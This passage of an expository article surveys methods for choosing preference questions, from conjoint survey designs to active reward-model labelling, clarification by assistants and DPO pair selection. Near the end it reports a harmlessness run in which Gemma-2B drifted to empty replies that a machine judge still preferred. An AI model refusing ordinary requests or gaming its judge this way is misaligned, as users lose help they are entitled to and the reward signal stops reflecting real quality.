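Toubia and Hauser brought this idea to conjoint analysis. Managers, they argued, seldom act on a single weight. A maker of electronic devices wants to know whether customers value a feature more than the price increase needed to pay for it, which is a question about two weights at once. They list the combinations a manager cares about as the rows of a matrix M and put the importance of each on the diagonal of a matrix W. For a survey of q questions with design matrix X, their criterion is

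M₁-error = q · tr(W M (XᵀX)⁻¹ Mᵀ) / tr(W)

Apart from constants, this is tr(H I⁻¹) with H = MᵀWM. It applies to graded answers, where XᵀX serves as the Fisher information, and has been extended to forced choices.

Their device has five possible features, each costing $16.50 to provide, and the survey's high and low prices are $50 apart. A feature is worth adding if uⱼ − 0.33u_p is positive, where uⱼ is the weight on the feature and u_p is the weight on a $50 price cut. The textbook design for twelve questions sets every attribute to one of its two extremes and keeps the attributes uncorrelated. It estimates each weight with variance 0.083, but each of the five values of uⱼ − 0.33u_p with variance 0.092. In the retuned design, prices mostly sit between the extremes and rise with the number of features. This lowers the variance of those five estimates to 0.083, a 9.8% reduction.

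To find such designs, a computer starts from an existing questionnaire. For each question in turn, it tries every possible replacement and makes the swap that lowers the error most. It stops when no swap helps. Toubia and Hauser applied this method to random decisions and to a fast-food chain planning a trial in 24 restaurants.

| Case | Reduction in decision-relevant error |
|---|---|
| 1,000 random sets of combinations, equally important | 9.2% on average |
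| Random combinations of unequal importance | 14.4% on average |
| The same, with a design that wrongly assumed equal importance | 8.9% on average |
| Fast-food chain, some effects more important than others | 5.1% |
| Fast-food chain, combinations as well as importance | 30.5% |

The baseline is the textbook design in the first three rows and a D-optimal search in the last two. In the last row, the chain could afford a training programme or a new display but not both, so only three options mattered in each of its four districts. Choosing the right combinations helped more than judging their importance accurately.

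These variance reductions were calculated, not tested on respondents. Reducing variance by 10% reduces the sample needed by roughly 10%. For specialised drug-market studies at about $450 per respondent, Toubia and Hauser estimate that this would save $13,500 on a sample of 300. The same percentage saving on a $500,000 annotation contract would be $50,000.

A design that estimates all the relevant combinations with equal precision and uncorrelated errors can still be a poor one. In an example from Toubia and Hauser's *Technical Appendices to "On Managerially Efficient Experimental Designs"*, such a design has an average error a third higher than that of an ordinary design without those properties.

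### Adapting the questions to each person

Online surveys can adapt each question to the respondent's earlier answers. Toubia, Hauser and Simester's polyhedral method does this geometrically. With two attributes, the weights that fit a respondent's answers so far form a region of a plane. A forced choice between A and B divides that region with a line separating the weights that favour A from those that favour B, and the answer eliminates one side.

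The method looks for a line that passes through the centre of the region and crosses its longest axis at a right angle. A central cut makes the two answers about equally likely, and either answer leaves half the region. A 90/10 cut leaves 82% on average, because the answer usually leaves the larger piece. Cutting across the long axis reduces the uncertainty where it is greatest. To turn the line into a question, the software finds the two points where the long axis meets the edge of the region and builds one product to suit each.

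In simulations, the method did best when respondents differed a lot and answered consistently. Its geometry assumes that respondents make no mistakes, so one wrong answer can rule out their true weights, although the analyst can allow for errors when estimating the weights afterwards. Like a D-optimal design, the method reduces uncertainty wherever it is largest. In the sixty-question example, it would start asking about warmth as soon as warmth was the less certain weight, even though warmth counts for only a fifth as much in the decision.

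Adaptive questions can also bias the results. Adaptive conjoint analysis, a commercial method widely used in the early 2000s, asks people to rate on a graded scale how strongly they prefer one option to another. It picks pairs predicted to be nearly tied, a rule called utility balance. Hauser and Toubia (2005), in *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis*, showed that utility balance inflates the estimated weights, small ones proportionally more.

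For example, suppose two features are worth 30 and 20 to a respondent. The first question is about the difference, which is 10, but the answer is equally likely to be 15 too high or 15 too low. Later answers are exact.

- If the respondent answers 25, the second feature looks smaller. The nearest thing to a tie is then that feature against nothing, so the software asks about it and learns that it is worth 20. Adding 25 gives an estimate of 45 for the first feature.
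- If the respondent answers −5, the first feature looks smaller. The software asks about that one, learns that it is worth 30, and estimates the second at 35.

The estimates average 37.5 and 27.5, which are 25% and 37.5% too high. This happens because the first error determines which question comes second, and whichever feature the software doesn't ask about gets an inflated estimate. The errors would have cancelled out if the software had always asked about the second feature next. Hauser and Toubia compare the bias to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is likely to be someone who overestimated the prize.

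In a simulation of 1,000 identical respondents, the smallest of ten weights came out 18% too high and the largest 12% too high. The resulting errors in estimates of what people would pay were modest. For one feature the estimate was $142 instead of $150, which would matter if the feature cost $145. Drawing new response errors for the same questions removed the bias, as the explanation predicts. In a real survey about laptop bags, 80 people answered adaptive questions and 88 answered a fixed set. The estimated value of a handle was $28 from the adaptive answers and $16 from the fixed ones, so a $20 handle would be worth buying by the first estimate but not the second. The bias may not explain the whole gap, because the two groups were different people and their answers were noisy.

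The problem seems to be specific to graded answers. For forced choices, Hauser and Toubia found no significant difference in bias between polyhedral questions and a fixed design. Near-ties also have an advantage in forced choices, because pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is highest at one half. They have no such advantage with graded answers, and a survey made up of near-ties reveals little about the overall size of the weights. In the simulations, adaptive questions were 26.5% less efficient than fixed ones. A developer whose annotators mark replies as "slightly better" or "much better" should therefore be careful about choosing pairs that look tied.

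### D-optimal designs for reward models

Researchers began applying these methods to language-model preferences in earnest in 2024. Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, treat each prompt and its candidate answers as a list, with a vector of features for each answer. Before collecting any labels, their algorithm calculates how often to ask about each list, choosing the rates that maximise the determinant of the information matrix. It then samples lists at those rates, estimates the feature weights and ranks the answers. Scheid and colleagues (2024) also applied optimal design to reward modelling, which they treated as a search for the best reply.

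Mukherjee and colleagues extended a classical theorem by Kiefer and Wolfowitz to lists, showing that the D-optimal sampling rates also minimise the largest prediction variance on any list. With d features and n rounds of feedback, the worst squared prediction error shrinks roughly as d²/n, however many lists there are. Uniform sampling doesn't have this guarantee. In their example, only one of L lists contains information about a certain feature, so uniform sampling reaches that list on average once every L rounds.

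The D-optimal design for that example puts half the questions on the one unusual list. With 1,000 lists, that makes sense for a developer who needs a tolerable answer on every list. But a developer who wants the lowest average error across all the lists should put only about 3% of the questions there. Mukherjee and colleagues mention an average-error objective but leave it for future work.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, object to D-optimal designs for a different reason. They want a reward model that picks the right winner in every pair, which requires only the correct sign for each reward gap. D-optimal designs, and the related G-optimal designs that minimise the largest prediction variance, take into account the width of each gap's confidence interval but not its location. If a gap is estimated at 3 ± 2, the winner is already clear. A gap of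 0.2 ± 0.5 could favour either reply, even though its interval is narrower.

Zhao and Jun's simpler algorithm scores each pair by the half-width of its interval minus the distance of the estimate from zero. The two pairs above score −1 and 0.3, so the algorithm selects the second. Zhao and Jun prove that this rule can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. In one constructed case, each of d pairs depends on its own weight, and all the gaps are 1 except one small gap, ε. Choosing pairs by interval width alone takes on the order of d/ε² labels, because the method keeps returning to pairs it has already settled. Their rule takes on the order of d + 1/ε². For 100 pairs and a small gap of 0.1, that is 200 labels instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

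They also tested the rule on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless comparisons. They kept a small language model fixed, trained only a final layer on top of it, and collected labels in batches of 50. Averaged over 50 runs, their method was the most accurate on held-out pairs. The D-optimal method did well early and then improved slowly, while choosing the pairs closest to a tie started slowly and caught up. When the resulting reward models chose the best of eight replies, the new method beat all five alternatives according to two automated judges. Some of the confidence intervals included zero, and the lead over D-optimal design was smaller than the lead over most of the other methods.

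A survey designed to get every winner right can use many of its labels on pairs that matter little to the decision. In the constructed case, about half of the 200 labels go to the pair with a gap of 0.1, where roughly 52.5% of annotators would pick the better reply. A mistake on that pair does a tenth as much harm as a mistake on any other. Zhao and Jun defend their goal by arguing that a reward model should order all replies, not only find the best. That is reasonable for a model with many uses, but a developer with one choice to make could stop collecting labels much sooner. Zhao and Jun leave open how a reward model's accuracy affects the language model trained with it.

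Their other algorithm, which solves a full design problem in each round, addresses the hazard that Hauser and Toubia described. Its accuracy guarantee holds only if the choice of questions doesn't depend on the answers used in the final estimate. So it repeats all the selected questions at the end and estimates the weights from the new answers alone. This roughly doubles the number of labels needed in the main stage, and Zhao and Jun skipped this step in their experiments.

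### Choosing the quantity before the data

*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for leaderboards, which rank language models by comparing their replies. The analyst first chooses a score, such as a model's average win rate, and the method then selects the comparisons that give the narrowest confidence intervals within a budget. But a developer considering only the top two models doesn't need precise scores for the whole leaderboard.

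Sometimes a developer can also pay for the true answer instead of a preference. *Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) considers two AI models that each estimate some quantity, such as how risky a social media post is. A moderator can quickly say which estimate looks closer, at a cost of 1, or investigate to find the true answer, at a cost of ρ. The aim is to estimate a chosen quantity with as little variance as possible.

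Their rule compares the price ratio with the information ratio. Let e₁, e₂ and e₃ measure how much of the relevant variation the analyst can explain with the true answer, with a preference, and with the free AI estimates alone. If

ρ > (e₁ − e₃) / (e₂ − e₃)

the best budget includes some preferences. So if a true answer adds ten units of information to the free estimates and a preference adds two, preferences are worth buying once a true answer costs more than five times as much. This version of the rule assumes that the developer buys labels without looking at individual items. The full method also chooses which items deserve which label.

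Preferences can't replace true answers altogether. Dong and colleagues prove that if true answers contain any information that preferences lack, the variance grows without limit as the share of true answers falls to zero. For example, two estimates can both be far too low, and no number of votes for the closer one will show how far off they are.

The researchers tested the method on 5,512 online requests that people had rated for politeness, with true answers costing 20 to 200 times as much as preferences. It gave shorter confidence intervals than spending the whole budget on true answers, and the intervals still contained the true value about as often as they should. But they calculated the preferences from the human ratings, so the simulated annotator never made a mistake. Many questions about a chatbot's tone also have no true answer to buy. The method fits better where an expensive expert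 can settle the question, such as whether medical or legal information is accurate.

### More information, or a better decision

In the sixty-question example, a developer who starts with very vague beliefs gains about 0.42 bits more information from the even split than from the 50/10 split. The extra information is about warmth, which hardly affects the decision. *Goal-driven Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Robust Decision-Making Under Model Uncertainty* (Go, Qian and Yoon, 2026) compares the two aims in problems from science and medicine. Its method, GoBOED, uses preposterior analysis to choose the experiment with the lowest expected decision loss.

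In their simplest case, a sensor has to locate a source on a map, but the decision depends only on how far north the source is. Information gain peaks sharply at the centre of the map. The error in the north-south position is low all along a broad horizontal band, so the sensor could go almost anywhere in it.

In the second case, health officials can count infections on one day of an epidemic before setting quarantine rates. Information gain is highest on day 5, but the expected cost of the quarantine is close to its minimum from about day 7 to day 11, so the most informative day is too early for the best decision. The third case is a blood test taken before choosing a drug dose. Information gain is highest at hour 17, which is within the near-optimal range for choosing the dose, from about hour 15 to hour 23. Later hours in that range are slightly better, but someone who maximised information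 would lose little.

Go and colleagues conclude that the range of nearly optimal designs is wider than information gain suggests. They prove that if the decision depends on only some directions in the space of unknowns, reducing uncertainty in the others leaves their objective unchanged. This helps explain the wide ranges but doesn't guarantee them. In the sixty-question example, the range is narrower for the decision than for joint precision. Splits from 45/15 to 54/6 are within 5% of the best for the decision, while splits from 21/39 to 39/21 are within 5% of the best for joint precision. The GoBOED experiments also involve one measurement at a time, and none uses preference data. Survey teams can still adopt the practice of plotting how well many designs serve the decision instead of reporting only the best one. If the curve is flat, the team can choose whichever design is easiest to run.

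### When another decision comes along

The main objection to decision-weighted designs is that people often reuse preference data after the original decision has been made. A dataset collected to choose between two policies may later help train a reward model, and a design tuned to the first use can work poorly for the second.

Toubia and Hauser's retuned survey does badly if features turn out to cost more than it was designed for. They note that it measures the weight on price less precisely, and a calculation from their published design shows that the variance of that weight rises from 0.083 to 833. Each added feature raises the price by its cost, $16.50, and prices depart from that rule by only 25 cents. The survey therefore asks almost directly whether people want each feature at cost, and the answers make it hard to separate the value of a feature from the value of money. If the features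 turn out to cost $17, the retuned survey is less precise than the textbook one, with a variance 79% higher. At $20, its variance is 43 times that of the textbook survey.

A manufacturer who is unsure of the cost can avoid this by including several possible costs in M. The same approach works for a developer who can guess at later decisions. In the sixty-question example, suppose a future decision might depend on warmth alone. The 50/10 split measures warmth with a variance of 0.1, three times the variance under the even split. If the developer gives that future decision 10% of the importance, the best split becomes about 43/17, which raises the variance for the current decision by only 7% and lowers the variance for warmth to 0.059. The guess doesn't have to be exact. In Toubia and Hauser's simulations, designs based on the wrong importance still beat the textbook design 96% of the time.

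A D-optimal design is a sensible default for a developer who has no idea what the data will be for, because it also limits the worst prediction error. But an even split needs about 87 questions to serve the current decision as well as the 50/10 split does with sixty. A developer could instead ask the sixty tuned questions now and add twenty about warmth if the later decision arises, for a total of eighty. Warmth would then be measured as well as it was under the original 30/30 split, and if the later decision never comes, the total stays at sixty. Waiting makes less sense when the annotators are specialists whom the team had to book weeks ahead and may not get back.

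## Questions that separate the candidate policies

A developer who already has a few candidate policies can build questions from them. Suppose there are three policies and one user, who is equally likely to be either of two types. Policy A is worth 10 points to the first type and 0 to the second, and Policy B is the reverse. Policy C is a compromise worth 6 points to both.

If the developer asks nothing, they give the user C and earn 6, since A and B average only 5. If the developer first asks "A or B?" and the user answers correctly, the answer reveals the user's type and the matching policy earns 10, so the question is worth 4 points.

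"A or C?" is worth exactly as much. A user of the first type picks A and a user of the second type picks C. After hearing "C", the developer knows that B is worth 10 and provides it, even though B wasn't in the question.

### Good questions and good shortlists

The two questions differ if the user keeps the option they pick, because each question's pair of options is then a shortlist, and some shortlists are better than others.

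| Pair shown to the user | Payoff if the user keeps their pick | Payoff if the developer decides after hearing the pick |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 10 | 10 |
| A and C | 8 | 10 |
| B and C | 8 | 10 |

Viappiani and Boutilier (2020), in *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets*, proved that a system asking a single question doesn't have to choose between showing good options and showing informative ones. The shortlist of a given size with the highest expected payoff is also an optimal question of that size. The converse is false, since "A or C?" is an optimal question but a mediocre shortlist.

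To see why the theorem holds, let S be a set of options and write its two values as

shortlist(S) = E[max_{d in S} U(d, θ)]

question(S) = Σ_{d in S} P(user picks d) · max_{d′} E[U(d′, θ) | user picks d]

A set of options is worth at least as much when used as a question as when used as a shortlist, because the developer can provide whatever the user picked or find something better. The decisions the developer would make after each answer to a question S form a new shortlist, S′. For "A or C?" those decisions are A and B. A user choosing from S′ can take the option the developer would have assigned, so shortlist(S′) is at least question(S), and no question can beat the best shortlist.

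Ranking the options one by one and showing the top two doesn't produce a good shortlist. In Viappiani and Boutilier's laptop example, half the buyers care only about processor speed and half only about battery life. The two laptops with the highest average utility are both middling, and as a pair they are worth 0.6, compared with 1.0 for the fastest laptop and the one with the longest battery life. If answers are error-free, a developer gains nothing by asking about options that nobody could provide.

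The theorem covers only one question followed by a decision, so it has the same limitation as one-step lookahead. It also assumes that the person answering is the person the decision affects. Suppose half of all users belong to each type and everyone has to get the same policy. Asking one user "A or B?" is then worthless, because the developer already knows the mix and C earns 6 per user whatever the answer. Letting each user choose between A and B would still earn 10 per user.

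### When people pick the wrong option

If users make mistakes at a constant rate, however much is at stake, the theorem survives with a small change: it applies to sets of at most a given size. Under the Bradley-Terry model, in which people confuse similar options more often, it holds only approximately. If a gap of z between two options leads to a mistake with probability 1/(1 + e^(γz)), the expected loss from mistakes is

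z / (1 + e^(γz))

The expected loss from wrong choices is small when the gap is large, because people rarely choose wrongly, and when the gap is small, because little is at stake. It peaks at 0.279/γ, when the gap is about 1.28/γ and people choose wrongly 22% of the time. Viappiani and Boutilier prove that the best pair to recommend, used as a question, falls short of the best question by at most this amount. With k options, the limit is W((k − 1)/e)/γ, where W is the Lambert W function, the inverse of xeˣ.

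A guarantee of being within 0.279 of the best question's value is no help when the best question is worth less than that. In one of their examples, with very noisy answers and γ = 1, the best question among five options was worth only 0.020. The best shortlist, used as a question, was worth 0.005, a quarter as much.

Noise also makes the two questions in the opening example differ in value. Suppose users follow the Bradley-Terry model and pick the better option 95% of the time when the gap is 10 points. "A or B?" is then worth 3.5 points. "A or C?" is worth only 2.1, because the gap is 4 points for one type of user and 6 for the other, and they pick the better option 77% and 86% of the time. This is a practical reason to ask about policies that differ a lot, even when a subtler comparison would in principle reveal as much.

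### Searching a long list of options

With n options, finding the best pair to ask about means checking every decision after every answer to every pair, so the work grows roughly as n³. Searching for the best shortlist of two instead reduces this to n². A faster method starts with the best single option and adds whichever second option raises the shortlist's value most. Viappiani and Boutilier show that, with error-free answers, this method gets at least 75% of the best achievable payoff for a pair. In the opening example, it starts with C, adds A or B, and reaches 8 out of 10. If each option is then replaced with the decision that would follow from picking it, as in the proof, {A, C} becomes {A, B}.

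Even n² is too many when there are millions of options, as in an online catalogue. In *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation*, Vendrov, Lu and colleagues (2019) let the attributes of each option vary continuously, so that a computer can gradually adjust a pair of imaginary options to increase the pair's value of information. The computer then replaces them with the nearest real options. In their experiments, this did about as well as methods that search real options directly. They also used it to build questions that mention only a few attributes of each option, which are easier to answer, especially by voice.

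### Learning the difference between two policies

Annotators usually can't compare whole policies. They see one pair of replies, or a short clip of a robot moving, and the developer has to work out which of these small questions bear on the choice between policies. In *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021) proposed a method for this called IDRL, an early alternative to learning the reward accurately everywhere.

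In reinforcement learning, a policy moves through a series of states and collects a reward in each. Its expected return is

G(π) = Σ_s f_π(s) r(s)

where r(s) is the reward in state s and f_π(s) is how often the policy is expected to visit that state, with later visits counting for less. Uncertainty about the rewards creates uncertainty about the return. IDRL then works as follows:

1. Draw several reward functions from the posterior, so that each is a plausible account of what the person wants.
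2. Find the best policy for each one. These become the candidates.
3. Pick the two candidates, π₁ and π₂, whose difference in return is most uncertain.
4. Ask the question expected to reveal most about G(π₁) − G(π₂).
5. Update the posterior with the answer and repeat, refreshing the candidates from time to time.
6. At the end, train a policy on the average of the remaining reward estimates.

In step 3, the difference between A and B in the opening example is +10 or −10, with a standard deviation of 10. The difference between A and C is +4 or −6, with a standard deviation of 5. IDRL would therefore choose questions that separate A from B. Lindner and colleagues considered asking directly about which policy is best, but rejected this partly because it makes no difference which of two nearly equal policies is better.

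When the beliefs are normal distributions, step 4 reduces to choosing the question that leaves the smallest variance in G(π₁) − G(π₂). This is a decision-weighted design for a single combination of rewards. Unlike in the survey designs, the algorithm chooses the combination itself and can change it after every answer.

Lindner and colleagues illustrate the method with a robot that collects food on a grid and can take only four steps. It isn't told how much its owner likes cherries, pears, apples or corn, but it can ask for a rating of each. Only two routes could be best. Both collect the cherry and neither collects the pear, so ratings of those two foods can't affect the choice, and the robot needs to ask only about apples and corn.

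### How well IDRL worked in simulation

In a larger test, simulated robots had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. After 20 ratings of short clips, the researchers trained a policy on the learned reward and measured its regret, which is how far its return fell below the best policy's.

| How the questions were chosen | Regret, swimming robot | Regret, four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 11.8 | 15 |
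| Most information about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| IDRL, candidates refreshed 20 times | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| IDRL, candidates chosen once | 7.6 | 12 |

Information gain did no better than random questions here. Its questions covered the whole corridor, while IDRL's started with clips near the start and moved farther along as the policy improved. The errors left in IDRL's reward function affected the policy less, though the function wasn't necessarily more accurate overall.

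The results were less clear with a neural network as the reward model. On eight standard movement tasks, with 1,400 comparisons each, IDRL learned faster on average than random selection, but it was worse on a few. In all of these experiments, a simulated expert answered the questions using the true reward function.

IDRL also takes much more computing, because it trains new policies to find its candidates. In the corridor tests it took about 40 hours, compared with two or three for the simpler methods. Choosing the candidates only once cut this to 10 or 20 hours but lost much of the improvement. The extra computing may be worthwhile when specialists answer the questions, but probably not when a label costs ten cents. Lindner and colleagues warn that the learned reward may not carry over well to other environments, because the questions concentrate on one choice.

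### Choosing questions by regret

A developer can also look for the worst possible mistake. Wilde and colleagues proposed maximum-regret selection in 2020. As Lindner and colleagues describe it, the method starts with a set of possible reward functions and the best policy for each. It then asks people to compare policies that do well under one reward function and badly under another. In the opening example, people would compare A and B.

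Maximum regret requires people to compare complete runs of two policies, while IDRL can learn about the same two policies from ratings of single states or short clips. Of Lindner and colleagues' tests, only a driving simulator suited maximum regret. In that test, IDRL found a better policy with fewer questions than maximum regret did, though its lead over plain information gain was small.

A developer who has a list of possible users but no probabilities for them can still use regret. The cautious choice is the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. In the example this is C, which is never more than 4 points short of the best policy, while A and B can each be 10 points short. A common rule is to ask the user to compare the cautious choice with the policy that could beat it by the most, which here means "C or A?" or "C or B?". Viappiani and Boutilier report that this works well in practice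 but has no strong guarantee. They also prove, in a version of their theorem for this setting, that the shortlist with the smallest worst-case regret is the question that guarantees the largest reduction in regret.

### Ten questions about recorded behaviour

IDRL assumes that trying out new policies is cheap. Sometimes a developer has only a fixed set of recordings, such as logs from a robot, and can't safely collect more. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, choose questions for that situation. OPRIDE trains several reward models on resampled versions of the answers so far, and for each one a value function, which estimates the future reward available from any point. If V₁ and V₂ are two of these value functions, the method looks for recordings a and b that maximise

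|[V₁(a) − V₂(a)] − [V₁(b) − V₂(b)]|

Suppose V₁ gives the recordings 8 and 3, and V₂ gives them 4 and 7. The score is |4 − (−4)| = 8, because the two value functions disagree about which recording is better and by how much. If V₁ gave them 9 and 8 while V₂ gave them 4 and 3, the score would be zero. The value functions would differ by 5 points on each recording, but both would rate the first 1 point higher than the second, so asking a person to compare the recordings would not help distinguish V₁ from V₂.

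OPRIDE also gives less weight to future rewards where the value functions disagree most, which protects the final policy against rewards the model has overestimated.

With ten questions per task, OPRIDE averaged 61 on 24 simulated robot-arm tasks, compared with 53 for IDRL, and did better on 21 of them. Part of this lead may come from the protection against overestimates. A separate comparison on seven tasks kept that protection and changed only the questions. The average score was 83 with OPRIDE's questions, 58 with random ones, and 57 with pairs on which the reward models disagreed. Two tasks accounted for most of OPRIDE's gain over random questions.

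On some tasks, the answers made little difference to the score. On one pushing task, a policy trained with every reward set to zero scored 57.5 and OPRIDE scored 59.1. On a soccer task, reversing the true reward gave 44.0, against 45.4 for OPRIDE. A policy can learn reasonable behaviour from the recordings alone, so a high score doesn't prove that the questions were good. The answers mattered more on a sweeping task, where the zero reward scored 29.0 and OPRIDE scored 78.5.

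The recordings also limit how much questions can help, however many are asked. Yang and colleagues prove a bound on the loss with separate terms for the recordings and the answers. More answers shrink only the answer terms. The recording terms depend on how well the recordings cover the best policy's behaviour, and if that behaviour is missing, the bound guarantees nothing.

### Value per unit of cost

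So far every question has used the same amount of resources. Burnat (2026), in *QUIVER*, considers a designer who must trade off several goals, such as the weight, strength and price of a product. The designer can use 5 units of resources to test another design, 1 unit to ask a client which of two designs they prefer, or 1.15 units to ask for an indifference adjustment, which is how much design B would have to change on one goal for the client to like it as much as design A. An annotator could similarly say how much shorter a reply would have to be for them to like it as much as another.

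QUIVER takes whichever action has the highest expected improvement per unit of cost. It therefore chooses an adjustment over a comparison when

(information from the adjustment) / (information from the comparison) > (cost of the adjustment) / (cost of the comparison)

In an experiment, 83 roofing professionals needed about 15% more time and effort for adjustments. At that rate, an adjustment has to provide at least 15% more information to justify the extra time and effort.

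Burnat tested QUIVER on four standard problems with simulated clients and a budget of 500 units. On the two easy problems, every method ended with almost no regret. On the hardest, QUIVER's average regret was 2.82, compared with 3.77 for testing designs without asking any questions and 3.90 for using only one type of question. But there were just five runs, and the standard deviations were 0.9 to 1.5, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

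The type of question may not be what helped QUIVER. Comparisons alone and adjustments alone had the same average regret on both hard problems. QUIVER asked about 36 questions on every problem and spent roughly 92% of its budget on testing designs, whereas the versions with a single question type asked around 350 to 400 questions. If QUIVER's lead is real, the likelier reason is that it had more of its budget left to find good designs. A developer could similarly waste money by comparing mediocre policies very precisely instead of training another one.

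QUIVER scores a test by the expected gain in utility but a question by the reduction in uncertainty about the client's preferences, so its score is not a true value of information. Multiplying every payoff by ten would make tests look ten times as attractive without changing the score for questions. That score also counts information that has no effect on the decision.

### Asking the user or acting now

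An AI assistant faces a smaller version of this problem whenever it must either ask about an ambiguous request or guess what the user meant. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) introduces REVOIR, a system that calculates which is better.

REVOIR has a language model propose several interpretations of the request and give each a weight. It then drafts possible questions, simulates the user's answer under each interpretation, and estimates how good its response would be after each answer. It asks the best question if

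expected payoff after the answer − cost of the question − cost of the answer > expected payoff of acting now

If the user can correct a mistake, the assistant can also learn what they want by acting. Suppose the assistant in the opening example can ask "A or B?", which subtracts 1 point in total. Asking earns 10 − 1 = 9, more than the 6 from giving the user C. But if the user can reject a wrong policy and say what they wanted, and this also subtracts 1 point, the assistant should try A. Half the time A is right and earns 10. The other half, the user corrects it and the assistant earns 9, for an average of 9.5. Acting first is better than asking as long as a correction subtracts less than 2 points, because the user has to make one only half the time. If the action can't be undone, the assistant should ask.

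Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested this on ambiguous questions. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, when the conversation ended with the assistant's answer. ReAct is a standard method in which the model reasons in words and decides for itself whether to ask. A larger word allowance means the user minds long messages less.

| Method | Questions asked | Correctness (0 to 1) |
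|---|---|---|
| Answer immediately | 0 | 0.495 |
| ReAct | 3.8 | 0.541 |
| REVOIR, smallest word allowance | 1.9 | 0.537 |
| REVOIR, largest word allowance | 5.6 | 0.553 |
| Information gain in place of REVOIR's payoff, largest allowance | 9.1 | 0.536 |

REVOIR was about as accurate as ReAct and asked half as many questions, but it used around four times as many tokens. The information-gain version kept asking questions after the answers had stopped improving the response. When users could correct mistakes, REVOIR with the largest allowance asked 2.6 questions instead of 5.6 and relied on 1.3 corrections, while the information-gain version still asked 8.5 questions.

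The gain was larger in a simulated kitchen, where an assistant prepared meals for people with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56% of preferences for users it had no examples from, while a model trained specifically to ask clarifying questions satisfied about 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. REVOIR did have examples of other users' preferences, and without them it satisfied 49.5%.

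Language models played the users in these experiments. To check the question-answering results, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues showed 89 conversations to people and asked whether the final answer would have satisfied them. People agreed with the simulated user in 72 cases. But people would have accepted 10 of the 18 answers the simulated user rejected. Real users may therefore correct an assistant less often than REVOIR predicts, including when its answer is wrong.

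REVOIR looks only one question ahead. In the kitchen, it also had to ask all its questions before starting to cook, rather than waiting to see which ones became necessary.

### Missing policies and unexpected users

IDRL considers only policies that are best for at least one plausible reward function, so it can leave out a good compromise. If C were worth 9.8 to both types instead of 6, the developer could get 9.8 without asking, and asking "A or B?" would add only 0.2. IDRL's candidates would still be A and B, and their difference in return would still be +10 or −10, so IDRL would still rate the question as highly informative. The final training step would probably find C anyway, but only after the developer had collected answers that hardly mattered.

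Something like this happened in the tests of REVOIR, where Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite often answered an ambiguous question by covering several meanings at once. Asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, it listed the actors from several versions of the film. With extra reasoning, these direct answers scored higher than every method that asked questions. The scoring didn't penalise length, so the compromise was almost as good as knowing what the user meant. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues note that long answers won't suit every user. A developer can allow for this by adding a few deliberate compromises to the candidates, with a realistic penalty for length.

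Unexpected users are harder to deal with. Suppose a third type of user, unknown to the developer, values A at 0, B at 2 and C at 9. When the developer asks "A or B?", this user says B. The developer concludes that the user belongs to the second type and provides B, which is worth 2. Without the question, the developer would have provided C, which is worth 9.

A follow-up question, "B or C?", would expose the mistake. But a developer who is sure there are only two types already expects the answer to be B, so the question's calculated value of information is zero. IDRL would also skip it, because the developer's assumptions leave no uncertainty to resolve. Choosing a small share of the comparisons at random gives the developer a chance to find such users, even though the value-of-information calculation would never justify it.

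## Targeted against random selection in language-model training

Choosing comparisons at random takes almost no computing and covers whatever the model does. Several teams have tested whether choosing more carefully works better for training a language model, and their results conflict. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent gain in win rate from targeted selection. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained better models with as little as a sixth of the labels.

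### An uncertainty rule that seldom beat random pairs

Oh and colleagues used online DPO, in which the policy keeps generating new replies during training, a judge labels some pairs of them, and the policy trains on the labels. They compared choosing pairs at random with a two-stage rule adapted from a 2024 method by Muldrew and colleagues, using the same number of labels for each. The rule first selects the prompts with the highest entropy, where the policy gives its own replies a low probability on average. From those prompts, it selects the pairs with the largest margin, which is the size of βΔ in the DPO loss.

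A large margin means that training has already pushed the policy towards one of the two replies. If the margin is 2, the label shifts the policy with a strength of only 0.12 when the judge agrees with the policy, but 0.88 when the judge disagrees. The rule therefore helps when it finds confident mistakes. At the start of training, every margin is zero, so the rule has no basis for choosing between questions.

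The tests covered four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, six machine judges and three kinds of task: harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. Oh and colleagues ran 27 combinations of these three times each and measured how often the judge preferred the trained policy to its starting point. Training on random pairs gave the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27, including all six in which a GPT-5 model was the judge. The largest gap among those six was 85% with random pairs against 66% with selected pairs.

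A high win rate was sometimes a bad sign. In one harmlessness test, Gemma-2B gradually stopped answering. By step 500 all 16 sampled replies were empty, yet the judge preferred them to the original model's replies more than 70% of the time. Oh and colleagues therefore also tracked accuracy on seven standard benchmarks. With two of the judges, training on random pairs for the harmlessness task lowered Gemma-2B's accuracy by an average of 9.6 and 12.4 points, while training on selected pairs barely lowered it. The losses varied widely between runs. The 9.6-point average had a standard deviation of 15.9, which is what three runs would show if one lost about 28 points and the other two hardly any.

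Selection only partly protected against large drops in accuracy. Average accuracy fell by more than nine points in six of the 27 combinations with random pairs and in three with selected pairs.

Each cycle of selecting, labelling and training took 181 seconds with the rule and 9 seconds without it. Whether this twentyfold slowdown matters depends on the price of a label. If the processor rents for $4 an hour, the extra time costs about 19 cents per cycle. That would buy ten to twenty synthetic labels, but not one human label, which costs a dollar or more.

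### Pairs with a clear winner

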